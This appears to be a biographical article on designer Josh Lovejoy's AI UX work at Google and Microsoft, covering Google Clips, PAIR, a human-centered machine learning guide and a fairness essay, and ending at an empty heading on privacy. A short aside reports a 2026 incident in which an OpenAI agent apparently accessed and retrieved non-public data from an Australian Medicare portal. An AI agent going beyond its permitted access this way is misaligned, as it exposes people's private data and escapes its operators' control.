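# Josh Lovejoy's career in AI design at Google and Microsoft

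## Lovejoy's roles before and at Google

Josh Lovejoy is a Seattle-based user experience designer who has spent most of his documented career on products that use artificial intelligence. At Google he worked on fairness in machine learning and led the AI side of the design of Google Clips, a small camera that took pictures automatically. He also led design for People + AI Research (PAIR), a company initiative on how people and AI work together. He then ran design for Microsoft's Ethics & Society group and was back at Google by mid-2021. He published a seven-point design guide with his colleague Jess Holbrook, as well as an essay and a talk on fairness.

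User experience (UX) design is the work of deciding how people understand, use and control a product. In an ordinary app, the designer decides what a button does, and programmers write rules that make it do that every time. In machine learning (ML), engineers build software that makes predictions from patterns in examples, called training data, rather than from hand-written rules. Each example usually has a label, a human judgement such as "cat" or "not cat", which the model learns to predict for new pictures.

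Labels can be much vaguer than "cat". For the Clips camera, according to Google Research's *Automatic Photography with Google Clips*, people compared pairs of short clips from more than 1,000 videos, making over 50 million comparisons. The team turned those comparisons into quality scores, then trained a model to estimate the score of any photograph the camera took. What counted as a good picture therefore depended on those people's taste. A designer who joins after that stage, to design the interface, has missed one of the main design decisions. Google's UX community used the term human-centered machine learning (HCML) for bringing design in earlier, which means starting ML products from human needs and testing them with people throughout.

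### Before Google

Before Google, Lovejoy "worked at Amazon and co-founded a startup," according to the speaker biography for his TEDx talk, which Net Literacy, a nonprofit that curates teaching material on AI, reposted in March 2019. Searches found no other account of his earlier career to confirm or contradict this, and no name for the startup, job title at Amazon or dates for either role.

His arrival at Google is nearly as poorly documented. The earliest record of him there is a patent application that Google filed on 24 June 2014, which lists "Joshua Lovejoy, Seattle" as the last of four inventors. *Modeling Distributed Systems* (Wang, Retford et al., 2016) describes software that tracks a large computer system whose parts depend on one another in ways that are hard to see. If one part changes state and another follows within a set time, the software records a link between them, along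 with the cause of the first change, such as a power surge or a jump in demand. It can test a link by varying the cause and checking whether the second part reacts, and can delete the link if it doesn't. An engineer can then ask which services a change would affect and get the answer as a graph, colour-coded by type of resource.

The patent is not about AI. The graph looks like the part a UX designer would contribute, though patents do not list which inventor contributed each feature.

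Patent Leaderboard's *Joshua Denali Lovejoy*, an entry in an online patent index, groups seven Google patents under one Seattle inventor, but they may not all belong to the designer. Two cover distributed systems and five cover a camera that selects its own images. The camera patents fit the designer well. *Low power framework for controlling image sensor mode* (Donsbach, Vanik and colleagues, 2021) lists him with Jess Holbrook and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who ran the Google AI team that Holbrook joined. The 2014 distributed-systems filing has the same inventor name, city and employer, but its link to the camera patents rests on the index. Lovejoy was probably at Google by the middle of 2014, but his start date is unknown.

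Patent dates also don't reliably show when Lovejoy's first period at Google ended. Google applied for the Donsbach patent in July 2020, more than a year after he had moved to Microsoft. Patents on the same camera had already been issued in December 2017, so the 2020 filing is not evidence that he was still at Google.

### From fairness to PAIR

The first job title on record dates from September 2017, when Lovejoy and Holbrook gave a public talk in San Francisco for designers new to machine learning. Google Design's *Design Is [Smart]*, the page for that talk, lists Lovejoy as a UX designer in the Research and Machine Intelligence group, "leading design and strategy for Google's ML Fairness efforts". ML fairness is work to keep ML systems from failing or harming people because of traits they cannot change. Google Design described his field as a mix of interaction design, machine learning and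 awareness of unconscious bias. The combination makes sense because a model can learn a prejudice shared by the people who label its data.

According to the TEDx biography, he also co-founded "a cross-company program dedicated to machine learning fairness". The wording leaves it unclear whether the program ran across Google's departments or between separate firms. The program's name and its other founders are also unknown.

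By early 2018 he had changed groups. *Method Podcast, Episode 9*, an interview released on 27 February (Google Design, 2018), describes him as a UX designer in the Experimental Design Group who also led UX for PAIR. The TEDx biography places him in the same group but gives him the more senior-sounding title of staff UX designer. He may have been promoted in between, or the podcast's producers may have left out his grade. The reason for the move is undocumented.

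Lovejoy worked on the Clips camera before his PAIR job, since his TEDx biography describes him as leading AI UX for the camera "most recently before that". The Clips job probably overlapped with his fairness work. In an essay for Google Design, he drew lessons from three years of building the camera's models, hardware and interface, and by February 2018 he was discussing the result on the podcast. The three years before that date include September 2017, when his official biography mentioned only fairness. His titles at Google therefore seem to give only a partial account of what he was doing at any one time.

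He left Google between the podcast and 31 May 2019, when he was due to speak as a Microsoft manager on a panel at AWE, an augmented reality conference (AWE, *Josh Lovejoy*, speaker page). The notes to a later podcast episode, Artificiality Institute's *Josh Lovejoy* (2021), mention his return to Google. Most dates in the table are those on which a role is documented, and start dates are missing for every post.

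| Date | Role | Where documented |
|---|---|---|
| Before Google, dates unknown | Worked at Amazon; co-founded a startup | Net Literacy, TEDx biography |
| 24 June 2014 | Co-inventor on a Google patent application (probably the same man); job title unknown | Wang and colleagues |
| September 2017 | UX designer, Research and Machine Intelligence group, Google; led design and strategy for ML fairness | Google Design, talk page |
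| Before the PAIR post, dates unknown | AI UX lead for Google Clips | Net Literacy, TEDx biography |
| 27 February 2018 | UX designer, Experimental Design Group, Google; UX lead for PAIR | Google Design, podcast page |
| Undated; reposted March 2019 | Staff UX designer, Experimental Design Group; UX lead for PAIR | Net Literacy, TEDx biography |
| By 31 May 2019 | Principal Design Manager, Microsoft; led design for Ethics & Society | AWE, speaker page |
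| By 29 June 2021 | UX manager, Privacy & Data Protection Office, Google | Artificiality Institute, podcast notes |

### What PAIR was for

Google announced PAIR on 10 July 2017. Its leaders were Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas, two research scientists at Google Brain, the company's machine learning research team, who had long worked together on data visualization. In the announcement, *PAIR*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2017) explained the reason for it. Speech recognition, image search and translation had improved quickly on technical measures, and they believed AI would be useful to more people if its builders had people in mind from the start.

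They split the research by who would benefit. Engineers needed better ways to build and understand ML systems. Professionals such as doctors, farmers and musicians needed AI that supported their work. For everyday users, the questions were whether the technology would include everyone and whether design could open up new uses for it. A designer like Lovejoy fits most easily into that last part. Wattenberg and Viégas proposed treating AI as "a material to design with", and compared it to computer graphics, which had led to new kinds of interface as well as better pictures. On this view, a designer helps decide what the technology is for, as well as refining the interface at the end.

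The first products were for engineers, though. Facets Overview and Facets Dive, which Google released free with the announcement, display training data so that engineers can look for problems in it. Wattenberg and Viégas argued that ML engineers have to debug their data as well as their code, because a fault in the training examples passes into the model and checking the code won't reveal it.

PAIR started with 12 full-time staff, who worked with two outside professors, Brendan Meade of Harvard and Hal Abelson of MIT, according to Engadget's *Google's 'PAIR' project wants AI and humans to get along* (2017). Engadget also noted that PAIR's mission closely resembled that of the Partnership on AI, which Google had helped launch the year before with Facebook, Microsoft, IBM and Amazon. Google said the two would complement each other.

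According to *Fernanda Viégas*, a profile from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, Viégas's team later released free tools for examining the fairness of ML systems and the reasons behind their predictions, and helped launch TensorFlow.js, which brought machine learning to the web. PAIR also published the People + AI Guidebook, a set of principles for designers, product managers and engineers, and the AI Explorables, a series of interactive articles for the general public.

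In Google's *Fernanda Viégas puts people at the heart of AI*, an interview from about 2020, Viégas described how the Google Flights team used the Guidebook. The team had been sending users alerts about the right time to buy a ticket, and users wondered why they should trust them. Designers used the Guidebook to make the case to their engineers for explaining the alerts, and together they redesigned the feature to show how the fare had moved over the past few months. Viégas said people responded well, though she was a co-founder describing her own project and gave no figures. The example still illustrates the kind of change PAIR wanted, because the redesign showed people the evidence behind the prediction.

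It is hard to tell how much of this Lovejoy shaped. He is an author, speaker or interviewee in at least six of the 22 entries in *People + AI Research*, Google Design's list of the initiative's articles, videos and guides, but his part in the Guidebook and the software tools is undocumented.

### Jess Holbrook's part

Lovejoy's and Holbrook's names often appear together, so their jobs are easy to confuse. When they gave their 2017 talk, Holbrook was a UX manager and UX researcher in the Research and Machine Intelligence group. He co-led PAIR as a whole and was UX lead for AIY Projects, Google's do-it-yourself AI kits. Lovejoy was a designer in the same group, and his later post at PAIR covered its UX work. UX researchers study what people need and how they behave, and designers decide how the product should respond, but the two men's published work combines both.

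Holbrook trained as a psychologist and worked at Microsoft and then Amazon before he joined Google's cloud business in about 2013. He described his move to AI in Awkward Silences' *UX Lessons from a Decade Researching AI with Jess Holbrook of Microsoft*, a podcast interview from April 2025. In about 2014 he heard Agüera y Arcas give a talk on the coming of deep learning, the type of machine learning behind most recent AI, and joined a team of Agüera y Arcas and ten engineers. Colleagues thought the move was odd because the career opportunities were in cloud computing and the AI group had no UX staff. Holbrook was briefly its only UX employee. He had no design meetings to attend, so he went to the scientists' meetings, where they reviewed research papers.

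The team built products with early vision and language models, and Holbrook and Lovejoy began writing up what they had learned about the UX of AI. They chose the name "human-centered machine learning" partly because, Holbrook recalled, people did not yet talk much about "AI". He said they then formed PAIR with Wattenberg and Viégas.

The "we" leaves it unclear whether Lovejoy was one of PAIR's founders. Google has named three co-founders: Viégas, Wattenberg and Holbrook. Lovejoy's own biographies describe him as leading UX for the initiative and don't claim that he founded it, although the TEDx one credits him with co-founding the fairness program. Most likely, his work with Holbrook contributed to PAIR and he took a leading post there afterwards. The announcement refers readers to a post on human-centered machine learning for more on the approach.

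Holbrook explained that approach at a PAIR conference in September 2017 and credited the guide he had written with Lovejoy. Joho the Blog's *[liveblog][PAIR] Jess Holbrook* consists of rough notes taken during the talk, and the blogger warns of errors, but the main contrast is clear. Holbrook said teams usually find some data, look for a problem it might solve, train a model and launch it if it seems to perform well enough. He wanted them to start with the problem, such as diagnosing plant diseases, and then assemble the data it requires, in this case labelled photographs of plants. He also wanted them to look for bias in the data before release, because outsiders too often found it afterwards. And he wanted ordinary people to be able to shape models for themselves, giving the example of a colleague who had built a raccoon detector from photographs of one pet raccoon.

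Holbrook later led UX research teams for responsible and generative AI at Meta, and by March 2026 he was head of UX research at Microsoft AI, according to the University of Washington's *UX Speaker Series*.

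## The design guide with Jess Holbrook and the fairness essay

The guide that Holbrook credited at the PAIR conference is *Human-Centered Machine Learning*, which he and Lovejoy published in 2017. IoT For All also published the full text, under the title *Human-Centered Design for Machine Learning*. Lovejoy and Holbrook wrote it for designers who were new to ML and unsure how they could help a team of engineers. They drew the advice from their work with Google's product teams and, they admitted, plenty of trial and error. The guide includes examples from Google products but no measurements, so it is practitioners' advice rather than a tested method.

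Their "Design Is [Smart]" talk was part of a monthly public series on the future of design. According to Google Design, the talk covered the basic concepts of ML, how ML fits into a designer's toolkit and how to build AI inclusively. The guide has little on inclusion beyond advice to discuss assumptions with a varied group of colleagues, although Lovejoy's job at the time was ML fairness. He addressed fairness in a TEDx talk and an essay.

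### The seven points

Lovejoy and Holbrook began by warning that ML won't identify which problem is worth solving. Designers still have to interview people, watch them at work, run surveys and read customer complaints. A team that skips this may build a very powerful system for a problem that hardly anyone has. They made an exception for pure exploration of what a technology can do, which they thought often inspired new products.

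The second point is that once a team has found a real need, it should ask whether ML would meet that need in a way that nothing else could. Gmail's reminder about forgotten attachments looks for words such as "attached". An ML system would probably catch more mistakes, but it would cost far more to build.

To help teams decide, Lovejoy and Holbrook had them answer three questions about a proposed feature. How would a human expert do this task today? What would you tell the expert so that they did better next time? What would a user want the expert to assume? Teams answer the second question four times, once for each possible outcome of a yes-or-no prediction: a correct yes, a correct no, a false alarm (false positive) and a miss (false negative). Engineers call the table of these outcomes a confusion matrix.

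For a feature that filters out internet trolls, the expert would be a moderator. If the team has to write down what it would tell a moderator who has just banned an innocent person, it will start thinking about appeals before anyone has trained a model. The Clips team also used the expert exercise.

After some sketching, the team places its ideas on a two-by-two grid, with the effect on users on one axis and how much ML would improve the idea on the other. Team members vote on both, and ideas that score high on both get priority. Engineers should join by this stage at the latest, because they know which ideas are realistic.

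The third point is about testing early. An ML product is hard to mock up because much of its value lies in how it responds to a particular person's data, and once a working model exists it is usually too late to change the design much. One solution is to ask participants to bring their own photos, contacts or film recommendations, after explaining how the team will use these and when it will delete them. The researcher can then fake a good or bad recommendation and see how the participant explains it.

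The other solution is a Wizard of Oz test, in which participants believe they are using an automatic system but a colleague produces the responses out of sight. People who think they are dealing with an AI form a mental model of how it works and adjust their behaviour to suit. The designer can watch this before anyone has built the system. Mathewson and Pilarski (2022), in *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning*, cite Lovejoy and Holbrook's guide and identify a second use for the method, which is to give engineers a baseline for judging the real model.

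Both the system and users' mental models of it keep changing after launch, so the fifth point is to plan for both. Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, gets better at predicting the next word as a person accepts its suggestions. People who misunderstand a feedback loop like this invent rules for it and try to exploit them. Lovejoy and Holbrook called these beliefs "conspiracy theories". They advised teams to sit with users over a long period as well as track error rates, and to make feedback easy to give and show its results quickly.

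The sixth point covers labels for matters of taste, such as whether an article is interesting. Labelling is expensive, and bad labels can ruin a product, so the guide puts several cheap steps before it:

1. The team writes down its assumptions about what certain users will prefer in certain situations, then tries them out in a crude prototype.
2. It hires a handful of people who know the subject well, or trains a colleague to fill the role. Lovejoy and Holbrook's team called them "Content Specialists".
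3. The specialists choose examples from real user data for a second round of tests, with a polished prototype that participants take for a working AI.
4. If the assumptions hold up, the specialists make a broad set of examples of what the AI should produce. These guide data collection, supply the first labels and provide a framework for labelling on a large scale.

The specialists have a lot of influence in this process because the model first learns to imitate their judgement. The guide's only test of whether the specialists share the users' taste is the prototype sessions.

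In the guide's last point, Lovejoy and Holbrook asked designers to picture the worst micromanager they had worked for and to avoid treating engineers that way. There are many ways to approach an ML problem, and a designer who specifies too much too soon can narrow the engineers' thinking. Lovejoy and Holbrook recommended showing engineers stories, prototypes and clips from user research, and getting them used to testing early.

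### Choosing between mistakes

The fourth point, on errors, is the clearest example of a design decision that looks like an engineering one. Precision is the share of a system's positive results that are right, and recall is the share of true cases it finds. Raising one usually lowers the other. A search for "playground" in Google Photos favours recall. It returns a few pictures of children playing elsewhere, because users mind those less than missing the picture they wanted.

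Lovejoy and Holbrook's other example was a system that sorts people from trolls. They thought a person would be much more offended at being labelled a troll than a troll would be at being labelled a person. They gave no figures, so the ones below are invented. Of 1,000 accounts, 100 belong to trolls, and the team can choose between a loose filter and a strict one.

| Setting | Accounts flagged | Trolls caught | Trolls missed | People wrongly flagged | Precision | Recall |
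|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 120 | 80 | 20 | 40 | 67% | 80% |
| Strict | 55 | 50 | 50 | 5 | 91% | 50% |

The loose setting makes 60 errors and the strict one makes 55, so they are nearly tied if every mistake counts the same. Moving from loose to strict spares 35 innocent people but lets 30 more trolls through. Whether that is a good trade depends on what happens to a flagged account. If the site bans it, the loose setting throws out 40 people who did nothing wrong. If a moderator checks it first, those 40 mistakes only take some time to read, and the loose setting looks better.

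More training data might reduce both kinds of error, but the team still has to decide which kind is worse. Lovejoy and Holbrook were simplifying when they wrote that all errors are equal to an ML system. Engineers can weight one kind of error more heavily during training, but someone has to choose the weight.

### Two objections to the guide

Stevie Chancellor, a computer scientist at the University of Minnesota, quotes the guide's first point with approval in *Toward Practices for Human-Centered Machine Learning*, crediting Holbrook. Chancellor then goes further, arguing that sometimes nobody should build the system. The guide's grid can rule out ML for an idea, but it doesn't account for people who don't want the product at all.

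Chancellor also objects that HCML has no agreed meaning. Some researchers define it by values such as fairness, some by methods such as interviews, and others by fields of application such as health. Chancellor defines it as a set of practices that gives human and social concerns the same weight as technical innovation. The lack of an agreed definition does the guide little harm in practice, since a team can run a Wizard of Oz test without one, but it means the public learns very little when a company calls its work "human-centered".

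The more serious objection is that the guide concentrates on the user. In a summary for GroupLens, a research group at Minnesota, Chancellor gives the example of facial recognition in an airport, which also affects people who merely walk past the camera, people whose photographs went into the system, and passengers who opt out and wait longer at security. The troll filter has the same problem. Lovejoy and Holbrook considered how a person mislabeled by the filter would feel, but the 50 trolls that the strict setting misses will go on harassing other people, who may never know that the filter exists. A designer who interviewed only flagged users would not hear from the people being harassed.

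Jodi Forlizzi, a professor of human-computer interaction at Carnegie Mellon University, questions the order of work, arguing that with AI it can help to start from what the technology can do and look for uses afterwards, because a team may not yet know who its best user is. In Forlizzi's view, designers don't need to understand the algorithms, but they do need a feel for AI's capabilities, as they would for any other material. PAIR's founders also described AI as a material to design with, so the idea was familiar to Lovejoy's colleagues.

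Later research partly supports Forlizzi. *Making the Right Thing* (2025) notes that data science teams often propose products that customers don't want, while design teams propose ones that nobody can build. *Situated, Dynamic, and Subjective* (2026) adds that designers who start from users sometimes choose problems that don't need AI. The guide's grid should identify those problems, but it can only sort ideas people already have, and a designer who doesn't know what a model can do may never think of the best ones.

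Teams can start from capability without using the most advanced model, but they had been overlooking the easy opportunities. *Exploring the Innovation Opportunities for Pre-trained Models* (2025) collected 40 commercially successful AI features and found that 25 needed only moderate model performance to be valuable.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the guide makes an exception for exploration. Forlizzi's order seems better for a new technology whose uses are unclear, and Lovejoy and Holbrook's seems better for a team that already has customers with a known problem.

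### "Fair Is Not the Default"

The video of Lovejoy's TEDx talk had only about 5,000 views when the nonprofit Net Literacy recommended it in *Fair is not the default* (2019). He revised the talk as an essay for Google Design, *Fair Is Not the Default*. In it, he said he had helped lead a "company-wide effort" on ML fairness for the previous year or so. If this is the program that his TEDx biography calls "cross-company", it ran inside Google. KJ Pittl, also of Google, used the essay's title phrase in a conference talk in May 2018, according to ADSEI's *Fairness is not the default* (2018), and it is unclear who used it first.

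Lovejoy held every product intended for wide use to the standard of ML fairness. He thought most failures to meet it came from defaults, assumptions that seem too obvious to mention, rather than malice. His opening example is a photograph of a crowd in Venice in which everyone seems to be about the same height. The heads line up because the photographer was of average height. A much taller or shorter person would have seen more variation in height.

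He then turned to car safety. Until 2011, US rules did not require frontal crash tests with a female dummy, and women were 47% more likely than men to suffer severe injuries in a crash. Lovejoy attributed this higher risk to the lack of testing. The figure alone isn't enough to establish that, because other differences between the crashes or the people in them could also have contributed.

The Kodak example is better evidence for his argument because it shows that harm can last for decades without anyone intending it. In the 1960s and 1970s, photo labs calibrated colour with "Shirley cards", reference pictures that always showed a white woman. Film developed to suit her complexion did badly with darker skin. By Lovejoy's account, Kodak improved its consumer film in 1995 only after chocolate companies and furniture makers complained about how their browns looked in advertisements.

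Lovejoy connected this history to ML with a Cornell study from the late 1970s. Participants watched a video of a baby reacting to something startling, such as a jack-in-the-box. They tended to see fear if they believed the baby was a girl and anger if they believed it was a boy. The same people could easily have labelled training data, and a model trained on their labels would have learned their assumption about boys and girls as if it were a fact about faces.

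Besides labelling data, people use their judgement to choose the data, decide that they are representative, and define what counts as success. The results then affect people, including the engineers, who see rankings and recommendations every day and draw on them when they build the next model. Lovejoy therefore described ML as a feedback loop and rejected the usual picture of a pipeline that turns data into neutral answers.

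Lovejoy's one example of a repair came from Google's game *Quick, Draw!*, which asked people to draw everyday objects and used the drawings to train a model. Most early players drew shoes that looked like sneakers, so the model failed to recognise other kinds, such as high heels. This was easy to fix, partly because everyone agrees that a high heel is a shoe. The team looked for drawings of the missing kinds, and Lovejoy reported that performance improved dramatically, though he gave no figures. He recommended PAIR's Facets tools for finding similar gaps in training data.

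### The Northpointe dispute

Criminal justice is much harder, and the essay is unreliable on it. Lovejoy wrote that in 2016 Northpointe developed software to predict whether defendants would reoffend if paroled. He added that, with everything else equal, being Black often more than doubled a defendant's risk score.

The software, COMPAS, was much older than that. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of its scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, where courts mainly used them to decide whom to release before trial. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, against 23% of white ones. The first error rate is close to double the second, but neither is adjusted for other differences between the groups. When ProPublica adjusted for criminal history, later offences,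 age and sex, Black defendants were 45% more likely than white ones to get a higher score, which is a large gap but much smaller than the one Lovejoy described.

He made a stronger point when he argued that leaving race out of a model does not make it fair, because other facts, such as income or postcode, can stand in for race. But he attributed this to the nature of deep learning, which COMPAS did not use. It relied on criminal records and a questionnaire.

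The essay also leaves out Northpointe's reply. The company argued that ProPublica had used the wrong test, and that a score is fair if it means the same thing for everyone who receives it. ProPublica's own counts broadly support the company on this. Among defendants COMPAS rated medium or high risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. In the guide's terms, ProPublica had found unequal rates of false alarms, while Northpointe was pointing to similar precision.

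Both can be true at once. Later in 2016 Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, proved that such measures must conflict unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect. Chouldechova's version rests on a short formula. If *b* is the share of a group that reoffends, *p* is precision and *r* is recall, then:

false positive rate = *b*/(1 − *b*) × (1 − *p*)/*p* × *r*

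In an invented example, a score for predicting reoffending has 70% precision and 70% recall in each of two groups of 100 people. In the first group, 50 people reoffend. The score flags 50 people and is wrong about 15, which is 30% of those who don't reoffend. In the second group, 30 people reoffend. The score flags 30 and is wrong about nine, or 13% of those who don't reoffend. The groups differ only in how many people reoffend, yet someone in the first who doesn't reoffend is more than twice as likely to be falsely flagged.

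Collecting more examples, as the *Quick, Draw!* team did, won't remove this conflict. Somebody has to decide which kind of unfairness matters more, much as the designer of the troll filter has to choose which errors to accept. The data may also be misleading, because police and courts record arrests and charges rather than crimes. Lovejoy noted elsewhere in the essay that Black Americans are arrested on drug charges at four times the rate of white Americans despite using drugs at equal rates. That is a stronger criticism of risk scores than the one he made of Northpointe, because it casts doubt on the labels.

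### Robots and human decisions

Lovejoy dismissed fears of a robot uprising, joking that focus groups on AI take only seconds to bring up *The Terminator*, and argued that human decisions would shape the future instead. An incident in June 2026 makes this contrast between machines and human decisions look too simple. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into an Australian Medicare data portal and retrieved non-public data, and the government did not hear of it until September, according to two 2026 Information Age articles, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* and *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend", as Martin reported in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (2026), although archived code suggests that the portal may have been open to anyone. In Lovejoy's defence,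 people deployed the agent, and did so without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

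## Designing the Google Clips camera

The guide's exercise of asking how a human expert would do a task started with Google Clips, a square camera small enough to clip to the back of a chair. The owner twisted the lens to turn it on, and its software then controlled when it recorded. The software scanned for familiar people, dogs and cats, and saved silent bursts of about seven seconds. According to Engadget's *Google Clips review* (2018), each burst consisted of about 105 still images taken at 15 frames a second, and the owner could export any of them. The camera had no screen, and its battery lasted about three hours.

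All the recognition ran on the camera. According to Google's launch post, Clips needed no account or data connection, and recordings stayed on the device until the owner saved or shared them. On-device processing also saved power and time. Lovejoy said one reason for investing in Clips was to show the world private, on-device machine learning.

Google announced the camera in October 2017 and put it on sale in the United States for $249 on 27 February 2018. Lovejoy had published his case study, *The UX of AI*, on Google's design site by 22 February, when the camera retailer Adorama cited it in *Google Clips AI Camera Learned To Automatically Take Good Shots* (2018). The case study is therefore an insider's account from before the public had used the camera. He also presented it at the AAAI Spring Symposia, a set of AI research meetings held at Stanford on 26–28 March, where it is listed as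 Lovejoy (2018), *The UX of AI*.

### Finding the experts

Lovejoy started with new parents, who want to record moments that pass quickly but end up watching them on a phone screen. They also collect far more photographs than they will ever look at. The team wanted a camera that would take the pictures while the parent stayed in the scene.

Labels were a problem because the people the camera was for didn't sort their own pictures. So Lovejoy looked for an expert to learn from, and the closest he could think of was a wedding photographer. He wrote a vague job ad for a secret photography project and, with some luck, found a documentary filmmaker, a photojournalist and a fine arts photographer. Together they gathered footage from people on the team and tried to work out what makes a moment memorable.

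Lovejoy reasoned that "if a human can't perform the task, then neither can an AI." This was a sensible way to find training labels, because people can't label good moments unless they can recognise them, but it has failed as a general claim. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, used its AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859 (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that computer checks confirmed the proof. Nobody had an accepted proof when Claude's appeared, though Alessandro Maria Masullo had drafted a rival one without AI, which mathematicians were still checking on 24 November.

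### Simple examples and things to ignore

The first training examples failed. The team had assumed that a model shown footage the experts found beautiful would learn to find more. They had long conversations about depth of field, dramatic lighting and storytelling, all of which depend on common sense that a model lacks. Lovejoy compared the approach to teaching English to a two-year-old by reading them Shakespeare.

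The team went back to simple, consistent examples. A student will usually point out when two examples don't fit together, but an algorithm treats them as equally valuable unless engineers direct it otherwise. Each example also had to be consistent within itself, with every frame showing what the model was meant to predict. Lovejoy contrasted a clip in which a child stayed in shot throughout with one in which the child was in focus and in frame about 5% of the time.

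Many of the useful examples showed things to ignore. The team trained models to recognise the inside of a pocket or purse, a finger over the lens, blur and sudden shaking. Lovejoy reported that ruling these out saved energy and significantly improved the quality of the remaining clips. The models also needed examples of good framing, because a face detector otherwise scores a face at the edge of the picture as highly as one in the centre.

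In his May 2018 engineering account for Google Research, the research scientist Aseem Agarwala wrote that Google had not tried to teach Clips about composition, colour balance or light, and he listed this as a design principle. Lovejoy's essay suggests that the team reached this principle partly by trying to teach the camera such things and failing. His version is more useful to other designers because it could help them avoid the same mistake.

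Avoiding repetition was harder. A person who has taken plenty of pictures of a child playing with blocks knows when to stop, but the camera needed signals to replace that judgement. One was time, since it shouldn't go too long without recording anything. Another was a change in colour, which often means that the place or activity has changed. The third was which familiar people were there and whether the owner was alone or in a group, because leaving someone out could make the owner feel that the camera had missed an important moment. Lovejoy admitted that the team was still working out how to cut repetition without losing good moments.

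### How the software scored a moment

According to Agarwala, the experts' selections were not enough to train the model because it needed to learn the degrees of quality between "perfect" and "terrible". Google therefore collected the 50 million paired comparisons from human raters, who were very consistent at choosing between two segments but less consistent at scoring one. Each video had tens of thousands of comparisons, enough to calculate how quality rose and fell over its length.

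Engineers then built the scoring system in stages:

1. Google's existing software could recognise more than 27,000 objects, concepts and actions, far too many for a small camera. The photographers chose the few hundred they thought most relevant, and the team added others that closely tracked the raters' preferences.
2. Engineers trained a compact model to imitate the larger software's output for those labels, within the camera's limits on power and heat.
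3. A further model converted the content of each frame into a quality score. It used piecewise linear regression, which fits a series of straight lines to the data.
4. The average of the frame scores gave the segment's "moment score". Engineers trained the system so that the segment people preferred would get the higher score as often as possible.

For a segment of *n* frames with quality scores *q*₁ to *q*ₙ, the calculation was:

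moment score = (*q*₁ + *q*₂ + … + *q*ₙ)/*n*

Averaging frame scores favors steady interest over a brief highlight. For example, a hypothetical segment whose frames all score 0.5 would score higher than one in which 5% of the frames score 1 and the rest score 0.1, because the second averages only 0.145. This matches Lovejoy's preference for examples that stay consistent throughout, but a parent might want the brief highlight.

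Google added bonuses for faces, especially familiar ones, and for smiles and pets. The bonus for familiar faces was important because the raters presumably didn't know the people in the videos. Lovejoy acknowledged that people judge their own photographs partly by personal history, which the raters' comparisons could not capture.

To save power, the camera usually took one frame a second. If a frame scored above a threshold, which depended on how much had recently been recorded, the camera switched to 15 frames a second and saved a clip at the first peak in quality. It also grouped similar moments and limited the number of clips in each group. Before sending clips to the phone, it reviewed everything it had recorded and left out the weaker and more repetitive clips.

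Google also tested whether the software worked equally well for different people. Engineers assembled balanced sets of videos showing people of different genders and skin tones, and kept the activity, length and surroundings the same. Every software change had to pass these tests, though Agarwala said the tests could not guarantee fairness in every situation. Lovejoy led ML fairness work at Google during the same period, but his part in these tests is undocumented.

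### The button and the extra clips

The early interface was much more elaborate than the final one. Lovejoy wrote that designers often take their ideas of future technology from films such as *Minority Report*, and his team did something similar for a while. Tests didn't expose the problem at first because participants saw fake content that meant nothing to them. The designers also worked with people who thought about AI as they did, and they liked their new designs enough to excuse participants' confusion.

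In Google's *Control and Simplicity in the Age of AI*, Gabe Clapper, the camera's design lead, said people found it hard to grasp the idea of a camera that takes pictures for you, so everything else about it had to be familiar. The first prototypes had no protruding lens or shutter button, and people struggled to understand what the devices did. The app assembled recordings into a ready-made movie, and users didn't know whether to keep all of it or only parts. The team made the hardware look like a camera and replaced the movie with separate clips, which users swiped right to keep or left to reject.

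In the Method podcast interview that Google (2018) released the day the camera went on sale, Lovejoy recalled "a fun internal debate" about the shutter button. The team first decided to leave the button out, then added it because it helped users trust the new technology. The app's viewfinder also let people take control. Clapper conceded that these features seemed to work against the aim of getting parents out from behind the lens, but said having them available eased the worry that the camera would miss something important.

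Showing users only good clips caused a different problem, Lovejoy told Google Design, because they assumed the camera had missed something. When the team showed them extra clips that users could delete, they became much more confident because they had the final say. Lovejoy thought the weaker clips also helped people understand what the camera was selecting for. In the guide's terms, the team gave up some precision for better recall, and a later high capture setting took this trade-off further.

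Some early users expected too much of the camera. One recorded himself washing dishes and got a dull loop of himself scrubbing a pan. Google added illustrated tips on what to film and how to frame it, which the app showed during setup while the camera updated.

Lovejoy repeated the guide's advice to test prototypes with users' own content. He thought this was far more useful than testing with real models if a team had to choose. But it can't show how people will react to the real model's mistakes.

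### Reviews

Reviews focused on those mistakes. Engadget's reviewer, Cherlynn Low, left the camera running for an hour near a curious terrier and got about a dozen clips, few of them interesting. The camera also missed friends laughing hard at a joke and Low hopping in front of it in imitation of a Google demonstration. Low still liked its simplicity and most of its results, but couldn't tell which moments the AI would select or why, and so had evidently not learned what to expect from the extra clips.

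The low-power mode may explain some of these misses, since a jump can start and end between frames taken a second apart. Google later added bonuses for hugs, kisses, jumping and dancing, which Agarwala said customers particularly wanted.

Other reviewers got better results. In a review for *Time*, *Google's Tiny New Camera Uses AI to Become Your Personal Photographer*, Eadicicco (2018) found only one empty frame among 70 automatic clips and gave the camera 3.5 stars out of five. Geoffrey Fowler of the *Washington Post* estimated that it had caught about half of what he would have chosen, in a review that the *Daily Herald* republished as *Google's tiny Clips camera isn't an evil all-seeing eye. Yet*. These small, informal trials in different homes don't provide an error rate, but they explain why potential buyers might have doubted that Clips could replace a phone.

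Making Clips look like a camera helped users and warned bystanders, but it interfered with the candid pictures Clips was supposed to take. According to 9to5Google's *Google Clips review roundup*, the reviewer for The Verge found that people recognised the camera at once and avoided it, posed for it or picked it up. This was especially a problem because Clips had to be close to its subject.

### Privacy objections

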